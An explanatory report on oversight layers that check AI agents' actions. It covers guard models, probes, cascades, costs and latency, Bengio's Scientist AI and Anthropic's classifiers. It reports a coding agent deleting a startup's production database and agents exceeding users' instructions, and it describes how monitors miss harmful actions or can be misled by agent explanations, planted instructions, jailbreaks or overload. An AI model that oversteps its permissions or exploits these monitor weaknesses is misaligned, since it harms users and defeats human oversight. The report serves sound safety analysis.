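# Adoption of AI oversight layers: cost, capability, competition and regulation

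## What an oversight layer does and who decides to install it

An oversight layer is a separate AI system that checks what an AI agent is about to do and can stop it. An agent is an AI system that completes a task by taking actions such as running code, editing files, sending messages or buying things, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. The model inside the layer, the overseer, estimates whether a proposed action would cause harm. Ordinary software then lets the action through or blocks it. Engineers also call these systems guardrails, monitors or guard models.

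Simple oversight layers already run inside commercial coding tools. The most developed proposal for a more ambitious one is Scientist AI, a project of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his Montreal nonprofit, LawZero. Its overseer would be a predictor with no goals of its own. Companies that sell agents compete on price, speed and capability, and a layer that checks their agents' actions can make those agents more expensive, slower and less capable. Whether the companies would install one depends a good deal on how it works.

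### One action, step by step

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. A single call to the firm's cloud provider, Railway, wiped the live data and the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's interface carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the agent had an access token with broad permissions.

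Suppose a similar agent works behind an oversight layer. A user asks it to "clear out the old test data". The agent lists the tables in the database, finds one named orders_tmp, and proposes a command to delete it. The name suggests scratch data, but the company's billing program reads the table every night.

The layer intercepts the command before it reaches the database. Fixed rules usually come first, because they cost almost nothing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an oversight layer called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a model checking them, while shell commands and most other actions that could do real damage go to the overseer. An organisation can also list actions that the layer must always deny or always refer to a person, and Anthropic applies those rules before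 the overseer runs. A command to delete a table would normally reach the overseer.

Designers choose how much context the overseer receives with each command. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the overseer receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action. Anthropic's overseer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but neither the agent's explanations nor the output of its tools. Explanations could let an agent talk its overseer into a mistake, for instance by writing that the user had already approved the deletion, and tool output could contain instructions planted by a hostile web page. Anthropic also found that adding this material made the overseer worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions. However, leaving it out gives the overseer less information. In the example, it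 would have the words "old test data" and a command to delete orders_tmp, with nothing to show whether the two match.

The layer uses this to estimate the risk of harm, such as a 6 percent chance that the deletion destroys data the company needs. It blocks the action if the estimated risk reaches a set threshold, so a threshold of 1 percent would stop the deletion and a threshold of 10 percent would allow it. Many working layers never produce a number. Anthropic's overseer answers yes or no, so the wording of its instructions determines the threshold. A fast first pass is instructed to err on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass, which reasons in writing, re-examines only what the first pass flagged. This arrangement is called a cascade: a cheap check covers everything, and a more expensive one covers only the suspicious cases.

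A block leaves the task unfinished, so the layer needs a fallback rule for what happens next. In *OSGuard*, the overseer returns a short explanation and the agent proposes another action from the same state. Claude Code does much the same, and the agent might rename the table instead of deleting it, or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code passes the decision to a person, or ends the program if there is no person to ask. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) proposes an overseer with three verdicts (execute, ask, refuse). It criticises layers that can only allow or block, because doubt about what the user wants calls for a different response from an action nobody should take. For orders_tmp, asking is the better outcome, since one question to the user settles whether to delete the table.

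The overseer's verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a harmless action that the layer flags or blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions treated this way. If the table really was scratch data, for example, a false alarm loses the agent some time. A miss is a harmful action that the layer lets through, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. For auto mode, Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions and a miss rate of 17 percent on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Lowering the threshold for flagging an action reduces misses but increases false alarms. How worthwhile that is depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a layer that approves everything is right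 99.9 percent of the time, even though it stops none of the harmful actions.

### Probes, classifiers and language models

The cheapest overseer is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the agent's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. In its simplest form a probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The agent computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. It does need access to the agent's internals, which a firm that rents a model over the internet does not have. (The word has a looser use as well: Anthropic calls the component that scans tool outputs for planted instructions a probe.)

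A small trained classifier is a separate model that reads text, and the best-known example is Llama Guard. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes it as a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that sorts prompts and responses into a fixed list of safety categories. Such classifiers suit chatbots better than agents, because the harm in an agent's action depends on the circumstances. A command to delete a table has the same wording whether the table is unneeded or holds the company's orders. *StepGuard* (2026) therefore trains its guard model on the agent's full sequence of actions. The model reports whether the action is unsafe, whether a source of risk is present, what type of risk it is and, optionally, at which step things went wrong. The first two judgements are separate because an agent may encounter a malicious instruction in a file and correctly ignore it.

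The more expensive overseers are full language models given written criteria. Anthropic's ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a capable general model, and could follow a script through to the command it would execute. Other designs use the language model to turn written requirements into checks. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, lists GuardAgent, which turns a safety request into checking code, and ShieldAgent, which extracts verifiable rules from policy documents and tests sequences of actions against them. A larger overseer narrows the capability gap, which is how much more capable the agent is than the model that checks it. But it also has the general faults of large language models, and an overseer that shares the agent's faults may treat them as acceptable.

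Bengio's answer to that worry is a predictive overseer, one that only estimates the probability of harm and pursues no goal of its own. Such an overseer is distinguished by its training, whatever its size, so asking an ordinary language model to forecast consequences does not produce one. Using an ordinary model this way also has a mixed record as a safety measure. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests it with four agents on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. When a forecast of harm could block an action, all four agents followed the safety rules better in the digital workflows, by roughly 3 to 10 points out of 100. In the household tasks, the share of runs that ended in confirmed safe success rose for one agent and fell for the other three.

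The forecasts were less reliable than their accuracy suggested. Most recorded steps were harmless, so a model could score well overall while missing many of the risky ones, and the forecasts were worse further ahead. Some of the safety gain remained even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and try again, regardless of the forecast. These results do not test Scientist AI, which would be trained differently, but they set the standard of evidence that a predictive overseer would have to meet.

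### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argued that the usual way of training AI, first to imitate human writing and then to produce answers or actions that score well, can give a system aims that nobody chose, including self-preservation. They proposed instead building a system that explains and predicts, and using it, among other things, as a guardrail for agents.

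That guardrail works in three steps. First, it generates a range of plausible readings of a rule. For example, "do not destroy data the company needs" may or may not cover a table that someone could rebuild from other records. Second, it estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of these readings. Third, it rejects the action if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Because violating any plausible reading counts, vague rules raise the estimate, which makes the guardrail cautious but presumably also causes false alarms. After a rejection, the layer might hand the task to a simpler AI with narrower powers, or to a person.

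Bengio and colleagues planned to begin by adapting existing language models, which could give risk estimates with short explanations. They planned to replace these later with a predictor trained from scratch, because a model that starts from human text might acquire human-like drives. Nobody has yet established what the replacement would cost.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the fuller design. Its central component is a predictor that takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability, Q(y | x). The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a starting belief on all the training data. Before training, a processing stage separates claims from facts. A forum post that says "tables ending in tmp are always safe to delete" enters the data as a record that somebody wrote those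 words, and the predictor must separately assign a probability to the advice being true. The designers hope this will let the predictor learn from human writing without imitating the people who wrote it.

Training then follows a rule the paper calls consequence invariance. The developers score the predictor on how well it accounts for a fixed body of data, and never on what happened after someone acted on its answers. If a company instead rewarded its overseer when customers complained less about interruptions, training would favour an overseer that reported low risk. The predictor may still forecast the consequences of an action, including those of its own answers, but none of those consequences affect its training score.

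Separate code that people can inspect determines what happens with a forecast. This guardrail code uses the predictor to estimate how much an output would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with withholding it, and withholds the output if the increase is too large. Human designers must define the harm in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question and do not resolve it. They also point out that withholding is not always the cautious choice. An agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage by stopping than by finishing, so a layer for agents needs a safe default action as well as a rule for blocking.

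### What the safety argument covers

The 2026 paper includes a mathematical argument about one particular danger: that training might by accident produce a predictor which systematically understates risk in a way that lets some harmful plan succeed. The argument begins from the observation that large harms of this sort need many wrong answers that fit together. Among all the predictors with about the same training error, those whose errors form such a pattern should be very rare. And since training never rewards consequences, it has no direct reason to seek them out. The result is an inequality:

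probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If such a C exists, the inequality follows by simple algebra. The only substantive question is whether R and C are small.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the scale with a mental-health chatbot that would cause serious harm only if the overseer let through 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. In the example, one predictor in a hundred makes any given one of those errors. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, which would be an unsafe assumption because a hidden aim, or a single deep misconception about how people come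 to harm, could produce all 10,000 errors together. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a flaw would itself be rare and that nothing in training favours it, which is plausible but still a conjecture. Nobody can compute C or R directly, and experiments could show that R is too large but could not, on their own, establish that it is small.

The argument does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, attacks through adversarial queries, or larger agents built around the predictor. It measures safety against what the training data justify believing, so a hazard missing from the data may go unnoticed. It also does not cover honest mistakes, which may be the most important gap for a commercial buyer. The theorem offers no protection against an isolated error, such as a wrong estimate about orders_tmp. That protection would have to come from the predictor's accuracy, and the paper's accuracy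 claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, acknowledges several of these limits, though in it the organisation's research director, Iulian Serban, calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for guarding the most advanced systems. There is no product yet, and the paper reports no trained system. It only lists requirements for the stage that separates claims from facts. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

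### Before the action or after it

The checks described so far are inline, meaning they must finish before the agent's action takes effect. An after-the-fact check examines the record once the agent has acted. The same model can often do both kinds of check. *StepGuard*, for example, gives its guard model either a finished record or the history so far plus the next proposed step.

Only the inline check could have prevented the table's deletion, but it makes the agent wait, a delay called latency. Both kinds of check also use extra computation, called compute overhead, which is usually given as a percentage of what the agent uses alone. An after-the-fact check can run overnight, on a sample, with a slower and better model. It cannot undo a deletion, but it can show which kinds of action the inline check misses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how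 the company used such a check to compare auto mode with human approval. A model graded the harm in sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, using a scale from 0 to 10 on which deleting rows from a production database counted as a 7. Harm of 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions.

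Some checks fall in between. When a Claude Code agent delegates part of a job to a second agent, the overseer reviews the second agent's completed actions before its results go back to the first. This is too late to prevent those actions, but a warning can still keep a problem from spreading.

### Who decides, and who pays

The developer sets the default. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Administrators at a firm that deploys the agent can override that default by fixing one mode for everyone or switching auto mode off, and they can tell the overseer which code repositories, storage and domains to trust. Individual users can also choose a mode, unless their employer has removed that option. According to Anthropic's figures from before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips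 permission checks.

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, so the decision to install an oversight layer rests almost entirely with the user. The developer can publish an overseer alongside the model but cannot make anyone run it. A regulator could in principle require any of these parties to install a layer, but it would have a better chance of enforcing the rule against a company that hosts a model than against someone who has downloaded a copy.

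The party that decides whether to install an oversight layer may not be the one that pays for it or benefits from it. Claude Code subscribers paid for the overseer's share of the computation until August 2026, when Anthropic took on the expense itself. In the PocketOS case, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway could each have put a check in front of the deletion, but the outage fell on PocketOS and the car rental businesses that relied on it. A developer that adds a layer takes on the computing expense, the delay and the complaints about false alarms, while much of the harm the layer prevents would have fallen on others.

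## What the overseer costs to train and run

An overseer's computing costs consist of a fixed cost for training and a further cost for each action it checks. A developer that uses an ordinary language model as its overseer pays almost nothing extra for training. Anthropic, for example, had already trained Sonnet 4.6 as a product before auto mode used it. A predictive overseer such as Scientist AI would be a new model, so someone would have to pay to train it before it could check any actions.

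### Training a second model

In an April 2026 interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast on AI risk, suggested to Bengio that using Scientist AI as a monitor would double the compute cost. A developer would build its agent in the usual way and also build an equally capable predictor. Bengio said this was "roughly right". The figure is a rough estimate made in conversation, and it concerns the cost of building the models more than the cost of each check.

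Earlier in the interview, Bengio said a guardrail should need less compute than a general agent because it specialises in predicting harm. The two answers are compatible if an equally capable overseer would double the cost and a weaker one would add less. But a weaker overseer might not be good enough, and Bengio himself warned that an agent could find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself.

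Bengio expects a predictor to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size. It would use the same kind of neural network, raw data and optimisation methods, but with a different training objective and differently formatted data. However, the design seems to add two steps that ordinary pretraining lacks. The first separates claims from facts across the whole body of training text. In the second, which happens during training, a component called the Explainer proposes unstated facts that might account for a statement, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate the cost of either step.

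LawZero cannot afford to train a full-scale model. At the time of the interview it had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy, while Bengio put the cost of training such a model from scratch in the "billions". In September 2026, according to LawZero, Canada and Germany announced funding of up to C$300 million (roughly US$200 million). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will also pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a computing partnership with two Canadian data centre companies. Even the full amount would cover only about a tenth of a training run costing US$2 billion.

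Bengio plans to use the money for a proof of concept to persuade companies or governments to pay for the rest. LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each with an open-weight model of the same size trained on the same data. If the new models were more honest and no less capable, a larger investment would be easier to justify. The comparison would not show whether the result holds for models the size of a commercial agent.

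### Fine-tuning and the guarantee it gives up

The cheaper route is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further. LawZero would take a model somebody else had trained, probably one that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and apply the Scientist AI objective and the relabelled data to it. This would cost far less than starting from scratch and produce a much more capable model than LawZero could train by itself. Bengio hopes to show that deceptive behaviour declines steadily as the fine-tuning continues.

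It will be harder to show that capability does not also decline. In LawZero's experiments, most open-weight models lost points on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. If so, a lower score after fine-tuning could mean the new objective had damaged the model, or only that the original score was inflated.

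Fine-tuning also gives up the mathematical guarantee. The bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor was C × R, where R depends on how rare dangerous predictors are before training starts. Bengio argues that R is tiny because training starts from a randomly initialised network, which can do nothing useful and is astronomically unlikely to carry out a complicated harmful plan. A pretrained language model has already learned to imitate people, including people who deceive, so there is no comparable reason to think that coordinated deception is rare among the models close to it. Bengio and colleagues therefore specify that the predictor must not start from a pretrained model, and they treat fine-tuned versions only as a source of evidence about the approach.

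Bengio thinks a fine-tuned overseer would "probably" be fine in practice. A company worried mainly about isolated mistakes would lose little by using one, because the guarantee never covered those mistakes. But if the company's worry is that the overseer itself might have a hidden aim, it would lose the main theoretical reason for preferring Scientist AI to an ordinary language model and would have to rely on test results instead.

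### Sharing one overseer

An overseer that reads text can check any company's agents, so several developers could share the cost of training one. Suppose five developers each spend T on training an agent. If each also trains an equally expensive overseer, their combined spending doubles from 5T to 10T. If they share one overseer equally, the total rises to 6T, and each developer pays 20 percent more instead of 100 percent. With N such developers, each pays an extra T/N.

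If an overseer cost $2 billion to train and made 100 billion checks before it went out of date, training would add 2 cents to the cost of each check. With five times as many checks, it would add 0.4 cents. A government or a foundation could pay for the training outright, leaving developers with only the running cost. Bengio named companies, governments and philanthropists as possible funders of a full-scale system.

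Sharing an overseer among developers has limits. The training cost recurs whenever agents improve enough to need a better overseer. A probe reads one model's activations, so each developer would need its own, although probes are cheap to train. If every developer relies on the same overseer, a hazard it fails to recognise goes undetected at all of them.

In the longer run, Bengio proposes training one network both to choose actions and to estimate their harm, which would eliminate the second model and the doubling of cost. But a company would then have to replace its agent with a Scientist AI trained at the same scale, a much bigger commitment than adding a check to the agent it already sells.

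### The cost of each check

Running costs depend heavily on how many actions need a thorough check. The compute overhead of a cascade is:

overhead = c1 + p × c2

c1 is the cost of the cheap check and c2 the cost of the expensive one, both as a percentage of what the agent spends on the same action. p is the share of actions that the cheap check escalates. Every action incurs c1, and escalated actions also incur c2.

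Suppose the cheap check costs 2 percent as much as the agent's own work, the expensive check costs 40 percent, and 5 percent of actions go on to the expensive check. The overhead is 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 4 percent, compared with 40 percent if the expensive check alone examined every action. Escalating 10 percent of actions would raise the overhead to 6 percent. Escalating none would still leave 2 percent, because the cheap check runs on every action.

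A cascade uses more computation than it saves when p is greater than 1 − c1/c2. In the example, this happens only if the first check escalates more than 95 percent of actions. If the first check used a third as much computation as the second, the limit would be 67 percent.

### Anthropic's classifiers, from 24 percent to 1 percent

Anthropic has published detailed cost figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a list of written rules about permitted and prohibited content. These classifiers guard against people misusing a chatbot, so their results do not transfer directly to agents, but the same cost formula applies.

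*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two versions of a system that uses classifiers to guard a model. For an early prototype, Anthropic fine-tuned the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. Their thresholds were so strict that the system refused about 44 percent of traffic. The improved version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for its classifiers. One read the user's message, and another scored the reply as the model produced it and could stop it partway through. On an automated test set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the guarded system refused more than 95 percent, compared with 14 percent for the model alone.

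This version raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent and its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues estimated the added cost by applying costs per unit of text to a sample of real queries, assuming an efficient implementation that stores and reuses repeated prompts. The classifiers were still cheaper than the alternatives compared, which used a full-size Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions.

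These figures are out of date. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) reported a successor, developed in stages, that uses much less compute. The paper's compute figures set the older design at 100, so a value of 3.5 means 3.5 percent of the older classifiers' compute, and a much smaller percentage of the compute used by the model they guard.

| System | Compute (older design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 test queries |
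|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the question | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

Reading the question and reply together made the system harder to fool but raised its cost by half, because a Haiku-sized model replaced the smaller one that had read the replies. The switch to a cascade of two classifiers then came with a 5.4-fold cut in cost, though a factor of three came from an updated classifier and more efficient engineering rather than from the cascade itself.

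The cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. If the expensive check costs 1 unit, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the cheap check accounts for 77 percent of it. Escalating fewer cases would therefore have saved little, and the next saving came from reducing the cost of the cheap check.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe. In their example, which uses Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Because c1 is close to zero with a probe, and the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, the total fell from 0.43 units to about 0.055, an eightfold drop that matches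 the one from 27.8 to 3.5 in the table.

In the finished system, the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55 percent and the classifier at 45 percent. In tests, the combination outperformed either one alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1 percent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Opus 4.0 is expensive to run, so the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

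The saving does not appear to have weakened the protection. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, two in 226,000 on the single classifier and five in 569,000 on the first cascade. Those counts are too small to rank the three systems, but all three had a lower rate of weaknesses than the older design, in which testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts.

OpenAI also uses a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast model that determines whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and a more expensive check that runs only if it does. Filtering by subject presumably escalates many harmless biology questions, whereas Anthropic trained its probe to detect attempts to obtain prohibited help.

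### Two refusal rates for the older system

The table lists a refusal rate of 0.073 percent for the older design, although the 2025 paper reported an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues cite both figures without explaining the difference, but the two papers measured different things.

The 2025 figure of 0.38 percent represents 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that the increase was not statistically significant. The figure also applied to a classifier for chemical weapons only. For the 2026 comparison, Anthropic rebuilt the older design with rules covering all four kinds of weapon and counted refusals in its first week on real traffic.

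The different thresholds probably account for most of the gap in refusal rates. In 2025 the researchers let the false alarm rate rise by up to 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In 2026 they set the classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat. The 2026 limit was about five times stricter, and the refusal rate was about five times lower. The match is partly coincidence, since the two limits were defined slightly differently.

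The difference affects how large the improvement in refusals looks. Anthropic advertises an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05. Within the 2026 table, the drop is about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The compute savings are better supported, because the table reports all four systems on the same scale.

### What a predictive overseer would add

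A predictive overseer could cost much more per check than a Haiku-sized classifier, even excluding training, partly because it may reason through possible explanations before answering. The predictor can also return a probability directly. When it reasons first, the Explainer proposes a set of relevant facts, the predictor judges whether each is true, and the system averages the results over several such sets. For orders_tmp, one set might include "a nightly program reads this table" and another "the table is left over from a data migration".

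Bengio and colleagues expect the averaging to improve predictions but do not estimate its cost. Since the system has to generate and evaluate each set separately, k sets should take about k times as much computation as one. Processing the shared background once could save a little, and running the sets in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. The random error in an average of k independent samples shrinks with the square root of k, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

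The guardrail also needs more than one probability, because it compares taking an action with withholding it and may have to do so for several kinds of harm. With five kinds of harm and ten sets of explanations for each estimate, one action would require 5 × 2 × 10 = 100 evaluations, unless the designers found a way to combine the questions. In the earlier example, averaging over ten sets would by itself raise c2 from 40 to 400 percent and the total overhead from 4 to 22 percent.

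A cascade would reduce this only if a cheap check could identify which actions need full review. That task is easier for Anthropic's classifiers because they look for a few kinds of prohibited help that come up in very few conversations. Even so, Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A chemical company would probably see a higher p than Anthropic's average customer.

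Agents can cause many kinds of harm, such as destroying data, leaking a password, spending money or sending a misleading message, often through an action that looks ordinary. A cheap check would have to do much of the expensive check's work to learn that the billing program reads orders_tmp. This kind of cascade also can't stop a harmful action that the cheap check lets through. If the cheap check escalates 60 percent of harmful actions and the expensive one catches 95 percent of those, the cascade catches 57 percent overall. Escalating more actions can raise that figure, but it also raises p and reduces the saving.

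The table below shows how much this matters. The figures are hypothetical, and they treat the cheap check as free.

| Overseer | c2 | p | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier for a narrow subject | 15% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Predictor as costly as the agent, one direct answer per action | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same predictor with ten sets of explanations, few escalations | 1,000% | 5% | 50% |
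| The same predictor with ten sets of explanations, many escalations | 1,000% | 30% | 300% |

Once a good predictive overseer exists, a developer might reduce the cost by training a probe to imitate its judgements, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they trained their probe on scores from a much larger classifier. Nobody knows whether a probe could learn to recognise harm this varied.

Fixed rules are a simpler way to save money. Auto mode, for example, exempts file reads and edits inside the project folder. If such rules cleared four out of five actions, and the cheap check escalated 30 percent of the rest, the overhead in the table's last row would fall from 300 to 60 percent. But no overseer would see the cleared actions, and an edit inside the project folder can introduce a bug that later corrupts the company's orders.

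## How long the agent waits for a check

An inline check takes time as well as computation. Extra hardware can only partly shorten the wait because some steps of the check must run in sequence.

### Where the time goes

When the agent proposes to delete orders_tmp, the command and its context travel over a network to the machine that runs the overseer, where they may queue behind other requests. The overseer then reads the context, which takes longer when there is more text. Some overseers write out their reasoning, one token at a time, before giving a verdict.

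Writing the answer can take far longer than the rest of the check. *StepGuard*, whose guard model has 4 billion parameters, writes several sentences of analysis before each verdict, about 196 tokens, and takes 599.9 milliseconds per check. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer for Uber's customer-facing agents that answers with a single token, allow or block. Its median time on one AI chip was 19 to 25 milliseconds. The two models do roughly similar amounts of computation per token, but the comparison is only a rough guide because the hardware and prompts differed.

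Some overseers are themselves agents that draw up a checklist and test the action against it. *ToolSafe* (2026) compared one of these, AGrail, with a trained guard model. AGrail took about eight times as long per check and was much less accurate.

### From one check to a whole task

If a task would take time T without any checks, and the layer makes n inline checks that take an average of t each, then:

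added time = n × t

share of total task time = (n × t) / (T + n × t)

*StepGuard* measured this delay on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking and travel bookings. The guard checked every tool call, meaning each time the agent used an outside program. The average task needed 4.22 checks at 599.9 milliseconds each, which added 2.53 seconds. That was 7.24 percent of the total time, so a task took about 35 seconds with the checks and would have taken about 32 without them.

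The formula leaves out whatever the agent does after a block. In the same test, checks by a rival guard model, ShieldAgent-THU, took 5.25 seconds per task, or 12.04 percent of the total, so a whole task took about 44 seconds. The rest of the task took about 38 seconds, six more than with StepGuard, although the agent and the tasks were the same. This is probably because ShieldAgent-THU blocked more harmless actions and the agent spent the extra time looking for alternatives.

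The share of time an agent spends waiting for a given check depends on how often the agent acts, not on the task's length. *AgentGuard* (2026), a study of coding agents, recorded an average of 21.8 tool calls in runs of 93.3 seconds. A 600-millisecond check before each call would add 13 seconds, or about 12 percent of the new total. At that pace, an hour of work would take more than eight minutes longer. An agent that spends most of the hour waiting for software tests to finish would make fewer calls, so the checks would delay it much less.

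An eight-minute wait may not matter to someone who has left an agent running and gone to lunch, but a chatbot user is watching for the first word. Suppose a chatbot normally starts showing its reply after half a second and finishes after six. If the layer has to check the complete reply before releasing it, a 600-millisecond check delays the first word from 0.5 seconds to 6.6. A robot's surroundings keep changing during a check, and an arm moving at one metre per second travels 60 centimetres in 600 milliseconds. The arm must therefore either pause before each movement or move before the check finishes.

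An automatic check can also save time if it replaces a person. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an oversight layer called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with this layer than in manual mode. This saves time for users who would otherwise approve commands by hand. Users who would otherwise run the agent with no checks lose some speed, but they can switch the layer off. OpenAI warned in an account of a code-reviewing agent it trained that people bypass safeguards that are slow or noisy.

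Some checks also take much longer than the average, so a layer needs a rule for what happens when no verdict arrives in time. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) treats a timeout as a block, which ends the task. If 1 percent of checks time out, independently, a task with 22 checks has a 20 percent chance of ending this way and a task with 100 checks has a 63 percent chance. Letting the action through after a timeout would keep the task running, but then the layer gives no protection when its servers are overloaded, and an attacker might overload them on purpose.

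### Uber's limit of 100 milliseconds

Uber's layer checks each message before the agent receives it and each reply before the user sees it. The company limited the delay by deciding what fraction of an application's response time the layer could use before people noticed. Nine out of ten calls to the overseer therefore had to finish within 100 milliseconds.

Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently meet this limit. Pal and colleagues attribute this to network and serving overhead. An overseer run by any outside organisation would face the same difficulty. Uber therefore turned to open-weight models it could run on its own servers, and compared five of them on requests to one of its agents.

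| Model | Median time | Harmless requests approved | Attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77–84% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 7% |

The fastest model would have rejected between a third and a half of legitimate requests. The models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were slower than the chosen one and worse at recognising harmless requests. The chosen model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which gives it much of a large model's accuracy at closer to a small model's speed.

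The limit also weakened security. Qwen3-VL-30B let through about half as many attacks as the chosen model and approved almost as many legitimate requests, but was 55 milliseconds slower. Uber later reduced the number of missed attacks by refining the written list of requests that each agent should accept.

Most of the remaining speed came from how Uber runs the model. About 93 percent of the text in each check is fixed instructions, so the system stores and reuses the results of processing them. It also rejects any prompt longer than 4,096 tokens, which affects 2.1 percent of traffic. In separate tests of the finished system at 5 to 50 requests per second, 90 percent of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. At 30 requests per second and above, the slowest 1 percent took longer than 100 milliseconds. These times exclude network and application delays.

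A coding agent would be harder to check this quickly. Uber's layer does not inspect the actions an agent takes between the user's message and the final reply, and the record of an hour's coding would far exceed 4,096 tokens. An overseer can store what it has already read of a session, but it still has to read each new file or test result its designers include. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* receives at most 20 earlier steps, so it has less to read but could miss a harmful plan spread over more steps.

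### Ways to shorten the wait

**Checking while the model writes.** The output classifier that Anthropic described in 2025 scored a reply as it appeared and could stop it partway. This lets the user start reading sooner, but harmful text, such as a leaked password, may appear on the screen before the classifier reacts. This is less of a problem for agents, because a command does nothing until it is complete. The overseer can read the history while the agent is still writing the command, and no protection is lost as long as the command doesn't run until the overseer has approved it.

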